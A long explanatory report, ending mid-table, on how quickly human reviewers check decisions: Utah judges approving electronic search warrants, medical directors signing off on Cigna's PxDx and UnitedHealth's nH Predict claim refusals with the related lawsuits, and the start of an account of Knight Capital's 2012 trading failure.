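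The insurer could run its software on old files for which it already knows the correct decision, and pass the software's mistakes to the reviewers. Suppose the reviewers miss 52 of 100 such mistakes, about 1.5 times the 35% miss rate for planted errors. If all the genuine errors come from the software, 48% is a better estimate of the detection rate than 65%. The 390 errors the reviewers found would then be 48% of a total of about 812, and about 422 would have got through, twice the earlier estimate.

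The insurer can also use planted errors to measure how much a longer review helps. It might randomly assign half of the 200 planted files to reviewers working at the usual pace and half to reviewers with twice as long. If they catch 58 of 100 at the usual pace and 72 of 100 with the extra time, the gain is 14 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 13 points either way. The extra time probably helps, but the insurer cannot yet tell how much. To narrow the margin to 5 points, it would need nearly 700 planted files in each group, which it could collect over several months.

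## Search warrants approved on a screen in Utah

Like the insurer's reviewers, a judge who approves search warrants reads a file that someone else has prepared and decides whether to approve it. In the United States, police must normally get a judge's approval before they search a home or a phone. The officer writes an affidavit, a sworn statement of the facts. The judge must find "probable cause", meaning a reasonable person would believe that a crime was likely committed and that the search would produce evidence of it. Under the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, the warrant must also describe the particular place to search and the things to seize.

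The Supreme Court wrote in 1948 that a "neutral and detached magistrate" should decide whether the evidence justifies a search, rather than an officer competing to solve crimes. This applies the maker-checker rule across two branches of government. But a bank employee who approves a payment can compare the entry with the customer's instruction, while the judge has only the officer's account. Nobody argues the other side, because the target of the search does not know about the request.

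### From a drive to a text message

Utah police used to travel to a judge to get a warrant signed, which could take hours, according to The Salt Lake Tribune's *New data show Utah judges are often spending less than three minutes*. The delay mattered most in drink-driving cases, because a suspect's body breaks down the alcohol while the officer looks for a judge. In 2007 the Utah Supreme Court accepted a warrantless search for this reason. The state responded in 2008 with an electronic system, e-Warrants, partly to bring a judge into searches that would otherwise have gone ahead without one.

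An officer now picks a template and fills in the facts, the place or person to search, and his own qualifications. In some districts, a prosecutor usually reads the application first. The system alerts the on-call judge by text message or email, at any hour. The judge opens the affidavit and clicks a thumbs-up to approve it or a thumbs-down to refuse. If she approves, the system supplies a mostly completed warrant.

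Judge James Blanch told The Salt Lake Tribune that he is on call for a week about every eight months and sets his ringtone to something like an air-raid siren so he won't miss a request at night. During these weeks, judges also deal with arrest warrants, protective orders and bail.

### How long the judges took

*Unwarranted Warrants?* (de Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley, Harvard Law Review, 2025) uses the system's records to time 33,465 applications that more than 3,200 officers made to 119 judges between March 2017 and January 2020.

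The system records, to the second, when the officer submits an affidavit, when the judge first opens it, when she decides, and when the officer serves the warrant. De Figueiredo and colleagues measured review time from the first opening to the decision. Earlier newspaper figures were measured from submission, so they included the time a request sat unread.

| Outcome | Applications | Fastest tenth took at most | Median | Three-quarters took at most |
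|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 29,817 | 0:57 | 2:50 | 5:13 |
| Refused | 2,195 | 2:33 | 6:54 | 11:58 |
| Withdrawn by the officer | 1,453 | 0:30 | 6:32 | 19:06 |
| All | 33,465 | 0:57 | 3:03 | 5:54 |

Times are in minutes and seconds. Excluding withdrawn applications, judges approved 93% on first submission. Officers can amend and resubmit a rejected application, and 98% of applications were eventually approved.

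Judges took more than twice as long to refuse a warrant as to approve one, even though they could in principle refuse at the first missing element and have to read everything before approving. De Figueiredo and colleagues infer that judges expect to approve and slow down only when something looks wrong. Part of the difference may be the time judges spend typing their reasons for refusing, which is included in the measured time.

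The measured time is the longest a judge can have spent on the document, because the clock keeps running if she turns to something else. De Figueiredo and colleagues discarded 17 reviews that lasted more than 60 hours. But the measured time excludes any discussion before she opens the file. Judge Todd Shaughnessy told The Salt Lake Tribune that an officer may have phoned the judge beforehand, though judges told the researchers that they rarely spoke to the officer. Some judges also complained that the software had thrown them out mid-review. The researchers found no sign that this restarted the clock, but acknowledge that their data might not show it.

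### Whether they read the affidavits

The median approved affidavit has 979 words, which would take just over four minutes to read at 238 words a minute, the average adult reading speed for nonfiction. The median approval took less than three minutes. De Figueiredo and colleagues conclude that judges skimmed or did not fully read at least half of the affidavits they approved.

They also found almost no correlation (0.069) between an affidavit's length and the time a judge spent on it. De Figueiredo called this a sign of "perfunctory reading" in UConn Today's *UConn Study of Warrant Reviews Exposes Need for Reform*. However, when he and his colleagues controlled for the judge, the type of warrant, the district and the time of day, every 600 extra words added about a minute to the review.

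The correlation probably understates the link. Some approvals took many hours, presumably because the judge had left the file open, and a few such cases can distort a correlation. Medians are less sensitive to them, so the last column of this table gives the median length for each type of crime divided by the median review time.

| Type of crime | Median words | Median review time | Words per minute |
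|---|---|---|---|
| Motor vehicle | 659 | 1:58 | 335 |
| Drugs (31 warrants only) | 852 | 2:08 | 399 |
| Property | 1,149 | 3:22 | 341 |
| Violence | 1,190 | 3:17 | 362 |
| Other | 1,403 | 3:25 | 411 |
| Vice and morals | 1,416 | 3:49 | 371 |

Affidavits about vice are about twice as long as those about motor vehicles, and judges spent about twice as long on them. This suggests that judges don't ignore length altogether, but it doesn't show that anyone read a particular affidavit properly.

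Judges and academics who saw the early results objected that much of an affidavit does not need to be read. About 188 words are the same in every general form, and another part lists the officer's qualifications. De Figueiredo and colleagues used a language model to pick out the facts of each case. These facts had a median length of 465 words, which takes an average reader just under two minutes. In the median case, a judge could have read all the facts at an ordinary pace and had most of a minute left to think and issue the warrant.

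The fastest approvals are much harder to defend. De Figueiredo and colleagues collected 1,863 approvals that took a minute or less, excluding drink-driving cases and resubmissions. The median review lasted 43 seconds, and the median affidavit contained 438 words of facts. A judge would have to read about 610 words a minute to finish those facts alone, with no time to consider them. In one case, the affidavit contained nearly 2,700 words of densely written facts, and the judge took 46 seconds to approve a night-time search in which police could enter without knocking.

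Shaughnessy also said that police may submit as many as 70 affidavits for one crime scene, with only a sentence or two changed, and that he skips to the new part. He thought that judges could read a simple drink-driving form in under 30 seconds. These points plausibly explain quick approvals of individual warrants, but excluding such warrants barely changes the median approval time. It rises from 2:50 to 3:11 without drink-driving cases and to 2:53 without resubmissions, and falls to 2:38 without affidavits that closely resemble another.

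Judges with more experience also tended to review applications faster, by about 13 seconds for each additional year on the bench. A veteran may recognise a sound application sooner, or may have stopped looking closely after seeing hundreds of similar ones. Since court staff do not assign judges at random, senior judges may also have chosen shifts with simpler cases.

### Errors in the approved warrants

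To see whether quick reviews let errors through, de Figueiredo and colleagues read a random sample of 231 approved warrants. They expected most to be sound, and found several with little or no basis for probable cause. In one, officers found a stolen gun under a car seat and got permission to take DNA from two suspects without explaining in the affidavit what the DNA would prove. In another, an officer traced an illegal download to one subscriber and got approval to search everyone living at the address. More often the faults were minor, such as missing addresses, bad grammar and confusing descriptions that the judge had apparently copied from the officer.

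They then read 40 of the warrants that judges had approved within a minute. Several gave officers broad access to phones or digital data without enough facts to justify it. In one application, the officer had put the description of a phone in the space for the premises. The judge approved it in 39 seconds. The resulting warrant named no owner or address and allowed police to seize "a rose gold iPhone with a clear case and broken screen protector". On its face, it covered any phone that fitted the description, though nobody seems to have been harmed.

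These examples show that errors get through, but not how often, because the article does not report how many of the 231 or the 40 were defective. They also do not show that fast reviews let through more errors than slow ones, because both samples contained similar faults and the researchers knew which warrants judges had approved quickly. The patent studies are better evidence on that point, since they follow the same examiners as their hours change.

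There is also no way to check the refusals. The courts keep the text of approved affidavits, but de Figueiredo and colleagues could not obtain any that judges had refused or officers had withdrawn. Sound applications that judges turned down would therefore not appear among the errors.

Judges would miss some errors even if they read warrant applications slowly. In 2020 police in Louisville, Kentucky, shot Breonna Taylor dead in her home while carrying out a search warrant. According to press reports that de Figueiredo and colleagues cite, the judge had signed five such warrants in 12 minutes, and investigations later showed that the police had lied under oath. With more time, the judge might have questioned the request to enter without knocking, for which the affidavit gave little or no evidence. She still could not have detected a plausible lie, because she had nothing to compare with the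 officer's account.

### Brief reviews before electronic warrants

Warrant reviews were at least as short when officers appeared in person, so the screen may not be the reason Utah's take about three minutes. For *The Search Warrant Process* (1985), Van Duizend, Sutton and Carter observed 84 warrant proceedings in 1980, as part of a wider project covering seven American cities. The median proceeding lasted two minutes and 12 seconds, 51 seconds less than the median review in Utah, and 65% ended within about two and a half minutes. A textbook chapter, *§ 10.02 The Warrant Application Process*, adds that judges reviewed 10% of applications in less than a minute and rejected fewer than 10%. These figures probably come from the same study.

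The comparison does not prove that electronic warrants made judges more careful. The Utah time includes interruptions and the work of issuing the warrant. In 1980, a judge could question the officer in person, affidavits may have been shorter, and some judges may have taken more care because researchers were watching. De Figueiredo and colleagues could not compare Utah before and after e-Warrants, because their records begin nine years after the system started. Still, neither study suggests that the electronic system shortened the review itself.

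Electronic approval shortened the travel and waiting. In 2016, judges approved half of Utah's search warrants within ten minutes of submission, including the time before they opened the file, according to The Salt Lake Tribune. Previously, an officer might have spent hours on the trip. The trip did not add a second review of the affidavit. The effort may have discouraged some weak applications, but it also discouraged good ones. Van Duizend and colleagues found judicial review inadequate, but they also thought that police sought warrants too rarely. They recommended making warrants quicker and easier to obtain, with someone screening the applications first.

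One would expect officers to apply more often when applying is easier, and submissions did rise, from 26.75 a day in 2017 to 36.56 in 2019 (up 37%) and 42.20 in January 2020. The newspaper figures also rose, from more than 8,400 warrants in the year from April 2016, according to Techdirt's *Disrupting The Fourth Amendment* (2018), to over 10,000 in the year from April 2018, according to The Salt Lake Tribune. But e-Warrants was already eight years old when these counts began, so the system cannot be the only reason. Phones and online accounts also hold more evidence than they used to, and in 2019 Utah began to require warrants for data from phone and internet companies.

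More applications do not necessarily mean more searches. About a fifth of the approved warrants were for evidence of drink-driving, which police could once collect without a judge's approval. There is also little sign that the growing number of applications made judges hurry. They approved nearly 60% of warrants in under three minutes in the year from April 2017, and about half in the following year.

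### What a high approval rate can show

Critics of the Utah courts, including the state's association of defence lawyers, fear that judges are "rubber-stamping" applications. The 98% approval rate alone does not confirm this, because it depends on what officers submit as well as on how well judges check it.

A first-round approval rate of 93% doesn't show how many defective applications judges catch. Suppose officers submit 1,000 applications and judges refuse 70 at the first attempt. If those 70 were the only defective ones, the judges made no mistakes. If 200 were defective, including those 70, the judges approved 130 bad warrants and caught only 35% of the defective applications.

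Bad applications are probably rare. Officers want a quick approval and gain nothing from a warrant that a court later overturns, so they learn what judges accept. Probable cause is also a low and vague standard. When researchers asked 166 judges in 1982 how certain one had to be to find probable cause, the answers ranged from 10% to 90% and averaged about 45%. Two competent judges could therefore disagree about a borderline case without either misreading the affidavit.

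The eventual approval rate of 98% also makes the judges look more lenient than they are. Officers failed to get approval the first time for about 10% of warrants, counting withdrawals, but later got it for roughly seven in ten of these. If an officer added a missing fact because a judge had refused, the judge's review worked, even though the warrant counts as an approval.

Differences between judges are more worrying than the overall rate. Some approved nearly everything, while colleagues in the same district approved less than 80%. In the most extreme cases, one judge's median review was nine or ten times as long as that of the fastest colleague in the district. So not every judge signs automatically, but the strength of the check depends on who is on call. Police officers told de Figueiredo and colleagues that they often held an application back until a more favourable judge came on shift.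 If they did this mainly with weak applications, the strict judges received better ones, and the judges' standards differ even more than the approval rates suggest.

Michael Drechsel, an assistant state court administrator, told The Salt Lake Tribune that speed was the wrong thing to measure. He wanted to know whether judges had approved searches without probable cause, and said the courts had not seen that happen. De Figueiredo and colleagues admit they do not know how long a review should take or what share of applications deserve approval. They suggest random audits, in which a second judge would review an hour of a colleague's decisions. If the second judge saw the applications without knowing the outcomes, an audit could supply the evidence Drechsel asks for. A required minimum time would be less useful, because a judge could wait it out without reading the application.

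Defence lawyer Steven Burton objected that a judge who approves a sound warrant without reading it is right only by coincidence. A low error rate would not refute his objection, because careful officers alone could produce one.

### Why a court cannot undo a search

Rick Schwermer, then Utah's court administrator, told The Salt Lake Tribune that a second check on warrants already existed. Once a case reaches court, a defence lawyer can argue that the warrant lacked probable cause. If the judge agrees, she may exclude the evidence.

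Defendants rarely win this way. Blanch had seen two such challenges in six years as a judge. In a 1983 study of 7,500 criminal cases in Illinois, Michigan and Pennsylvania, defendants asked the court to exclude physical evidence in fewer than 5% and succeeded in 0.69%. Prosecutors can generally use evidence obtained with an invalid warrant if the officers relied on the warrant in good faith. A judge's mistaken approval can therefore prevent a later challenge from excluding the evidence.

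Excluding the evidence also cannot restore the privacy people lose when officers enter their home or read their messages. To prevent that loss, someone must catch a mistake in the warrant before police carry it out, but the person with the most reason to object usually does not yet know about it. If police find nothing, there is normally no trial at which to challenge the warrant. Someone whose records police obtain from a phone company may never learn of the search.

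Judges do not usually learn what a search produced, either. Officers must file a list of what they seized, but the judges whom de Figueiredo and colleagues interviewed knew of no procedure that encouraged them to look at it. So a judge who approves many searches that find nothing may have no reason to read the next affidavit more carefully.

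## Health insurance claims and prior authorisation

Unlike the target of a Utah search warrant, who finds out too late, a patient whose health insurer refuses to pay normally hears about the decision and can challenge it. In the United States, appeals are the main way to correct a wrongful refusal. Insurers and outside reviewers reverse most of the refusals appealed to them, but the great majority of patients never appeal, so the insurer's first review is the only one they get. Software has made it much cheaper for an insurer to refuse.

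### From request to external review

A doctor often needs prior authorisation for an expensive scan or a planned operation, which means the insurer must agree in advance that the treatment meets its conditions for coverage. For most routine care, the doctor treats the patient first and then sends the insurer a claim for payment.

Requests and claims follow much the same route. The doctor's office sends codes for the diagnosis and treatment, with medical records if the insurer asks for them. Software checks that the patient has a valid policy and compares the codes with the insurer's rules. It may approve clear cases at once. A nurse or other clinician reads many of the rest and passes any they cannot approve to a medical director, a doctor who works for the insurer. Many states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer refuses it on medical grounds, according to the news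 organisation ProPublica.

The insurer then sends a notice with its reasons. The patient or the doctor can ask the insurer to look again (an internal appeal). If it still refuses, they can ask a reviewer outside the company to decide (external review). The table gives the main federal time limits for employer health plans. The insurer can extend some of these limits.

| Stage | Before treatment | After treatment |
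|---|---|---|
| First decision | 15 days, or 72 hours if urgent. The patient waits for care. | 30 days. The doctor or hospital waits for payment. |
| Internal appeal | 30 days, or 72 hours if urgent. The patient goes without care or pays for it. | 60 days. The patient or the hospital carries the bill. |
| External review | 45 days, or 72 hours if urgent. The patient still goes without or pays. | 45 days. The bill remains unpaid or the patient has paid it. |

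Automated screening takes seconds. Much of the delay after a refusal occurs because someone on the patient's side has to collect records and write the appeal, and the insurer keeps its money in the meantime.

If an insurer refuses a claim after treatment, the patient has already had the care, and a successful appeal can repair most of the damage by getting the bill paid. A refusal before treatment is harder to put right, because the illness may get worse during the appeal. An insurer can also stop paying partway through care, for example while a patient is recovering in a nursing home. The patient must then leave or pay for each further day until someone reverses the decision.

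### Cigna's PxDx

In March 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum used internal documents and interviews with former staff to describe a system that the insurer Cigna calls PxDx ("procedure-to-diagnosis"). Refusing a claim in the usual way, which involved a nurse and a medical director, could cost Cigna a few hundred dollars, so it simply paid many claims for cheap tests.

Alan Muney, a former paediatrician who joined Cigna in 2010, and his team listed tests and procedures with the diagnoses for which Cigna would accept each one. If a claim's diagnosis did not match the list, the software marked the claim for refusal. A medical director then signed the refusals in batches without opening the patients' files, according to former employees. One former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to submit 50 refusals.

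In 2014, Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to its PxDx list. It was paying every claim for the test without review, so there was no human review for PxDx to shorten. Officials estimated that the list would turn down more than 17,800 claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per refusal, which was less than an ordinary review would have cost. Cigna's earlier mistakes had been payments for tests its policy did not cover. Once it could refuse claims cheaply, it could stop those payments, but it could also refuse people who needed the test.

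Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims through PxDx and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total, according to the documents. One medical director refused 121,000 claims in two months. Spending one minute on each would have taken her about 2,000 hours, or a year of full-time work. ProPublica could not establish how many claims the system approved, so nobody outside Cigna can calculate what share it refused.

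One of the refused claims came from Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, for a $350 blood test in the autumn of 2021 that showed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna refused to pay because the test was "not medically necessary". He appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, although he had needed the test to discover one. An external reviewer found in his favour seven months after the test, and Cigna paid. The second doctor's letter referred to his records, so that review presumably took more than a second or two, but the extra time did not correct the decision because the doctor applied an unreasonable standard of necessity.

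Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It says that PxDx speeds up payment for correctly coded routine tests, and that the review doesn't prevent anyone from getting care because it happens after treatment. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing in which Cigna and the patients suing it each summarise their case, Cigna says the 1.2-second figure is inaccurate. It says its doctors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before they approved a refusal. In its formal answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) also denied that PxDx is an "algorithm".

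How long a medical director needs depends on what she is supposed to check. A computer can reliably tell whether two codes match, and a doctor adds little by looking at them for longer. She could notice that the clinic had entered the wrong code or that the list did not suit this patient, but only if she read the patient's file. Maryland's insurance regulator told ProPublica that state law expects company doctors to be objective and flexible in each case, and that this would be difficult for a doctor who merely rubber-stamped the software's output.

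Patients sued Cigna in a California federal court in 2023. Thomson Reuters' *Challenge to Use of Automated Algorithm in Benefit Decisions Allowed to Proceed* reports that some of their examples involved coding errors. On 31 March 2025 Judge Dale Drozd dismissed their claim that the health plans owed them the benefits, along with the remaining claims of three of the six plaintiffs. He allowed the other three to continue with a claim that Cigna had breached its duty to act in members' interests, and two of them to continue with an unfair competition claim. Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) attributes the decision to let these claims continue to Cigna's own requirement that a human doctor evaluate the need for care.

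Another plaintiff left the case in August 2026 under a *Joint Stipulation* (2026), so two remain. On 30 October they asked the court to let them represent a class of 3 million people (Hoff, 2026, *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*). The trial is set for 30 November 2027 (*Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026)). The surviving claims concern how Cigna reached its decisions, so a verdict may not establish how many of the refusals were medically wrong. A similar case is under way in Connecticut.

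### nH Predict and nursing-home stays

The dispute over nH Predict concerns patients who were still being treated. Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over, lets members choose a private plan, known as a Medicare Advantage plan. After a hospital stay, a member may need several weeks of nursing and therapy in a skilled nursing facility. Since July 2019, naviHealth has managed these stays for UnitedHealth, the country's largest Medicare Advantage insurer. A UnitedHealth subsidiary bought naviHealth in May 2020.

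nH Predict compares a patient with a database of about six million earlier ones. It estimates how long the patient will stay, how much therapy she will need, how far she will recover and where she will go afterwards.

Gene Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*. His family paid for nearly a year of care until he died. His estate and another family filed the *Class Action Complaint* (2023), alleging that UnitedHealth knew the software it used had a 90% error rate and counted on only about 0.2% of policyholders appealing. The *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) repeats the allegation that UnitedHealth used the software in place of medical professionals and overrode the patients'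 own doctors.

According to Healthcare Finance News, the news site STAT reported that naviHealth gave its staff a target of keeping stays within 1% of the predicted length. For a 20-day stay, 1% is less than five hours, so the target presumably applied to an average across many patients.

UnitedHealth denies that it uses nH Predict to decide coverage. A spokesperson told Healthcare Dive that decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the member's plan. According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), about 2,000 care coordinators, who are nurses, therapists and other licensed professionals, can approve care but cannot refuse it. Coordinators who cannot establish that a patient still needs a nursing facility refer the case to one of about 122 medical directors. The company says the medical director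 then applies Medicare's criteria to the individual patient and does not rely on nH Predict's prediction.

According to the same filing, coordinators use nH Predict to help set the dates on which they review a patient's stay, though they make the final choice. The prediction could therefore affect how long UnitedHealth pays even if no medical director ever sees it. Suppose the software predicts 17 days and the coordinator schedules a review for day 16. She has doubts and refers the case to the medical director, who refuses further payment. If the software had predicted 24 days, the review might have come a week later, and UnitedHealth would have paid for another week of care. A coordinator with a 1% target would also have a reason to refer patients who stay longer than predicted. Even without a target, she might trust the estimate too much because of automation bias.

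This matters more if the predictions are poor, and there are no public statistics on their accuracy, according to the American Council on Science and Health's *The AIgorithm That Said No*. A Senate investigation found that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. The increase is consistent with the plaintiffs' account, but it does not isolate the software's effect, because naviHealth also brought its own staff and procedures.

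On 13 February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the plaintiffs' claims against UnitedHealth because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let the plaintiffs argue that UnitedHealth broke its contract, since its plan documents say that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" make the decisions. The court will therefore decide whether UnitedHealth kept this promise, not whether each patient should have had more care.

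The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (9 March 2026) requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents about the software's purpose, its expected savings and its internal oversight. UnitedHealth must also disclose how it evaluated and paid the coordinators and medical directors, which may show whether the 1% target existed and what effect it had. It does not have to hand over the source code or the data behind the predictions, but it must produce all documents that analyse nH Predict, which would include any internal studies of its accuracy.

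In August 2026 the two sides were still disputing whether UnitedHealth could add a new defence. *Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend* (2026) argued that the defence came more than a year late. UnitedHealth Group filed its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) on 4 September. Magistrate Judge Elkins's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask for the case to proceed as a class action, and the case should be ready for trial in about December 2027. No court has yet ruled on whether the software decided anyone's coverage.

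### Why the overturn rate is not the error rate

The 90% figure in the complaint is the share of appealed refusals that were reversed. It does not measure how often nH Predict or UnitedHealth is wrong. According to Healthcare Finance News, the figure refers to appeals before federal administrative law judges. These judges normally hear a case only after two earlier appeals have failed, so the cases come from a small and unusually persistent group of patients.

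Medicare Advantage insurers made nearly 50 million decisions on prior authorisation in 2023 and refused 3.2 million requests, or about 6%, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered. Patients or doctors appealed about 12% of the refusals, and more than 80% of those appeals succeeded. Federal investigators found that about 95% of appeals over refused stays in skilled nursing facilities succeeded, and 97% did where naviHealth had processed the request.

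If exactly 12% of refusals were appealed and exactly 80% of those appeals succeeded, there were 384,000 appeals and about 307,000 overturned refusals. Nobody appealed the other 2.8 million refusals. An overturn rate of 80% is therefore compatible with anywhere from about 10% of all refusals being wrong, if every unappealed refusal was correct, to about 98%, if none were.

Some refusals are more likely to be appealed than others. A doctor is more likely to spend an hour on an appeal she expects to win, which would make unappealed refusals less often wrong than appealed ones. But a very ill patient with an excellent case may be too weak to appeal, or may die first. The notice can also discourage appeals. A patient in a nursing facility receives a standard notice that coverage will end, but according to UnitedHealth's memorandum she gets the detailed explanation only if she appeals, so she must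 decide whether to appeal before she can read it.

A successful appeal does not always mean that the first reviewer made a mistake. The doctor may have left out a record the first time and sent it with the appeal. Cigna says its medical directors would overturn a PxDx refusal if they received information showing the test was necessary. An insurer might also give in because arguing costs more than paying. An unsuccessful appeal does not prove the refusal was right, as van Terheyden's first appeal shows.

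Cathy McMorris Rodgers, who then chaired the House committee responsible for health, wrote to Cigna that about 80% of appealed refusals in Medicare Advantage are overturned. ProPublica reported that she suggested PxDx was making people pay for care their insurance should cover, if that rate was typical of Cigna's other business. Her worry was reasonable, but the two kinds of refusal are only loosely comparable. Medicare Advantage refusals of prior authorisation mostly concern costly care that has not yet happened, while PxDx reviewed claims for cheap tests already done. Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal a PxDx refusal.

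The 0.2% appeal rate in the complaint matches the rate PBS News Hour reported for more than 49 million refusals in 2021, but those federal data cover plans that people buy on the public insurance marketplace. In Medicare Advantage, the appeal rate for prior authorisation is about 60 times as high.

Finding the true error rate requires re-examining a random sample of refusals, including those that nobody appealed. The inspector general of the US health department published such a study in 2022. Its reviewers examined 250 refused requests for prior authorisation and 250 refused payment claims from one week in June 2019 at 15 large Medicare Advantage insurers. They found that 13% of the refused requests met Medicare's coverage rules and that insurers should have paid 18% of the refused claims. These figures are far below 80% or 90%, but still high enough to affect hundreds of thousands of people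 a year. They predate much of the current software and do not measure nH Predict's error rate specifically.

### Deadlines, doctors and the Medicare pilot

Since 1 January 2026, a federal rule has required Medicare Advantage plans to answer an ordinary request for prior authorisation within seven calendar days, down from 14, and an urgent one within 72 hours. The rule also covers Medicaid, the public programme for people on low incomes, and the related programme for children. It does not cover drugs, and its deadlines do not apply to employer plans or to insurers on the federal marketplace. An insurer must give a specific reason for a refusal. If it misses the deadline, the request is not automatically approved, but a Medicare Advantage member can appeal as if the plan had refused.

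In February 2024, the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency in charge of both programmes, issued guidance directly relevant to nH Predict. CMS told Medicare Advantage plans that they may use software to predict how long a patient will stay in a facility, but may not end payment based on the prediction alone and must first look at the patient's condition.

California's SB 1120, which took effect on 1 January 2025, allows only a licensed physician or another competent health professional to refuse or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Software must take account of the patient's own history and circumstances and may not rely solely on group data. State law already reserved these refusals for clinicians, and the Cigna plaintiffs rely on that older provision, to which SB 1120 adds the conditions on software. The new law covers any "artificial intelligence, algorithm,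 or other software tool", so showing that PxDx is not an algorithm would hardly help Cigna under it.

SB 1120 does not specify what a clinician must do before a signature counts as her decision, and a doctor did sign every PxDx refusal, even if only in batches. The law's reach is also limited, because federal law generally keeps states from regulating Medicare Advantage coverage or large employers' self-funded health plans.

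CMS is bringing prior authorisation to parts of traditional Medicare, which had seldom used it, with fewer than 400,000 reviews in 2023. The WISeR pilot (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) began in January 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington and will run for six years. Private technology companies use software to screen requests for treatments that CMS considers prone to overuse, such as skin substitutes, implanted nerve stimulators and some knee operations. A clinician must review a request before the company rejects it. Doctors can treat a patient without asking in advance, but they will then face a review before Medicare pays.

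CMS pays the companies a share of the spending they prevent, so they earn more if they turn down more requests. CMS adjusts the payments for quality, and doctors can resubmit a request as often as they like. But there is no formal appeal until the treatment has taken place and Medicare has refused the claim, so a count of appeals will miss requests that doctors abandoned after one or two attempts. The first year of the pilot ends on 31 December 2026, so there are no full-year results on refusals or reversals. CMS could learn more from a random sample of rejected requests than from the savings, because the savings don't show whether the companies stopped useless operations or useful ones.

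### Whether deadlines protect the reviewer's time

None of these rules sets a minimum time for a reviewer to spend on a case. The federal deadline limits how long the patient waits, and most of that wait is time in a queue.

In principle, an insurer can answer requests sooner without spending less time reviewing each one. Suppose it receives 1,000 requests a day and spends ten minutes on each. It needs about 167 hours of work a day, or 28 reviewers who each review for six hours, whether it answers after 14 days or after 7. To move from 14 days to 7, the reviewers have to clear a week's backlog once, perhaps with overtime. After that, they go back to handling 1,000 requests a day.

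The shorter deadline leaves less room for busy periods. Suppose the insurer can review 1,000 requests a day and usually answers after six days. If requests rise to 1,200 a day for ten days, the backlog grows by 2,000 cases and the wait rises to eight days. That meets the old 14-day limit but misses the new one. The rule allows the insurer either to pay for more reviewers or to cut each review from 10 minutes to 8 minutes 20 seconds.

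Time pressure could make reviewers more likely to approve or more likely to refuse. An insurer's reviewer, like a patent examiner, must give a reason for refusing, so she might approve when she is in a hurry. But if the software has already written the reason and put the case in a batch, as with PxDx, refusing takes less effort than opening the file.

The federal rule also requires the insurers it covers to publish yearly figures, including the share of requests they refuse and the average time from request to decision. If that average drops from five days to one, cases may be waiting for less time or reviewers may be spending less time on them, and readers can't tell which from the published average. An insurer could report review time separately, since its software probably records when a reviewer opens and closes each case.

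### What patients gain from faster approval

A patient who needs an operation or a bed at another hospital benefits when the insurer decides sooner. If software can approve her request while she is still in the doctor's office, she can book the treatment before she leaves. Quick payment also helps small clinics, which have to cover wages and rent while they wait. UnitedHealth says that predicting the length of a patient's stay in a nursing facility gives coordinators time to arrange home care or order safety equipment before the patient leaves.

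Automating approvals is also safer for patients than automating refusals, because a wrongful refusal can leave a sick person without care and with an appeal to write. If the software wrongly approves a test, the insurer usually just loses some money, which it may eventually recover through higher premiums. Some wrongful approvals do harm patients, since an unnecessary operation can injure someone.

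Automatic approvals can also give reviewers more time. In the example above, if software safely approves 700 of the 1,000 daily requests, the same 28 reviewers have about 33 minutes for each of the remaining 300. The insurer could instead keep the ten-minute review and employ only nine reviewers. Either way, 700 patients get an immediate answer, but the other 300 get a more careful review only if the insurer keeps its staff.

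## Stock orders executed faster than anyone can check

A patient can take months to challenge a refused claim, but a broker who sends a mistaken order to a stock exchange may have only milliseconds before another firm trades with it. No person can approve orders at that speed, so brokers rely on automatic limits and on staff who watch the trading and can stop it. These protections failed at the American broker Knight Capital in 2012 and partly worked in 2022 at the London arm of Citigroup, which lost just over a tenth as much as Knight.

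### From the trader to the exchange

When Lloyd Blankfein, the former chief executive of Goldman Sachs, started out, everyone on the trading floor could hear every mistake. Today, he says in *Lloyd Blankfein just put his finger on why even Goldman Sachs is* (Lichtenberg, 2026), a piece of software "could go out and do 70,000 transactions".

At a large bank, a trader types an order into an order management system, which checks it against the bank's limits. An algorithm then divides this "parent order" into many smaller "child orders", so that a big sale does not push the price down all at once. A common algorithm, volume-weighted average price (VWAP), sells more at times of day when the share usually trades heavily. A router sends each child order to an exchange, where a computer executes it by matching it with an order for the other side of the trade.

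The trader decides on the parent order and may have to confirm it. The algorithm sets the time and size of each child order, and nobody approves these orders individually.

Once a stock order executes, the firms on both sides are bound to the trade. Neither can back out before it settles, so there is almost no opportunity to correct an order after execution.

### Knight Capital on 1 August 2012

Knight Capital accounted for about 10% of trading in US-listed shares. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) settled its case against the firm with an order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), that describes what went wrong. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying the findings.

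Knight wrote new code for its router, SMARS, so that its customers could take part in a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders, due to launch on 1 August. The code reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on an order, that had once switched on a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg years earlier but never deleted it. Power Peg originally counted the shares it had traded and stopped when the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counting to another part of the program, which left Power Peg unable to detect when an order was complete, and did not retest it.

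| Time | Event |
|---|---|
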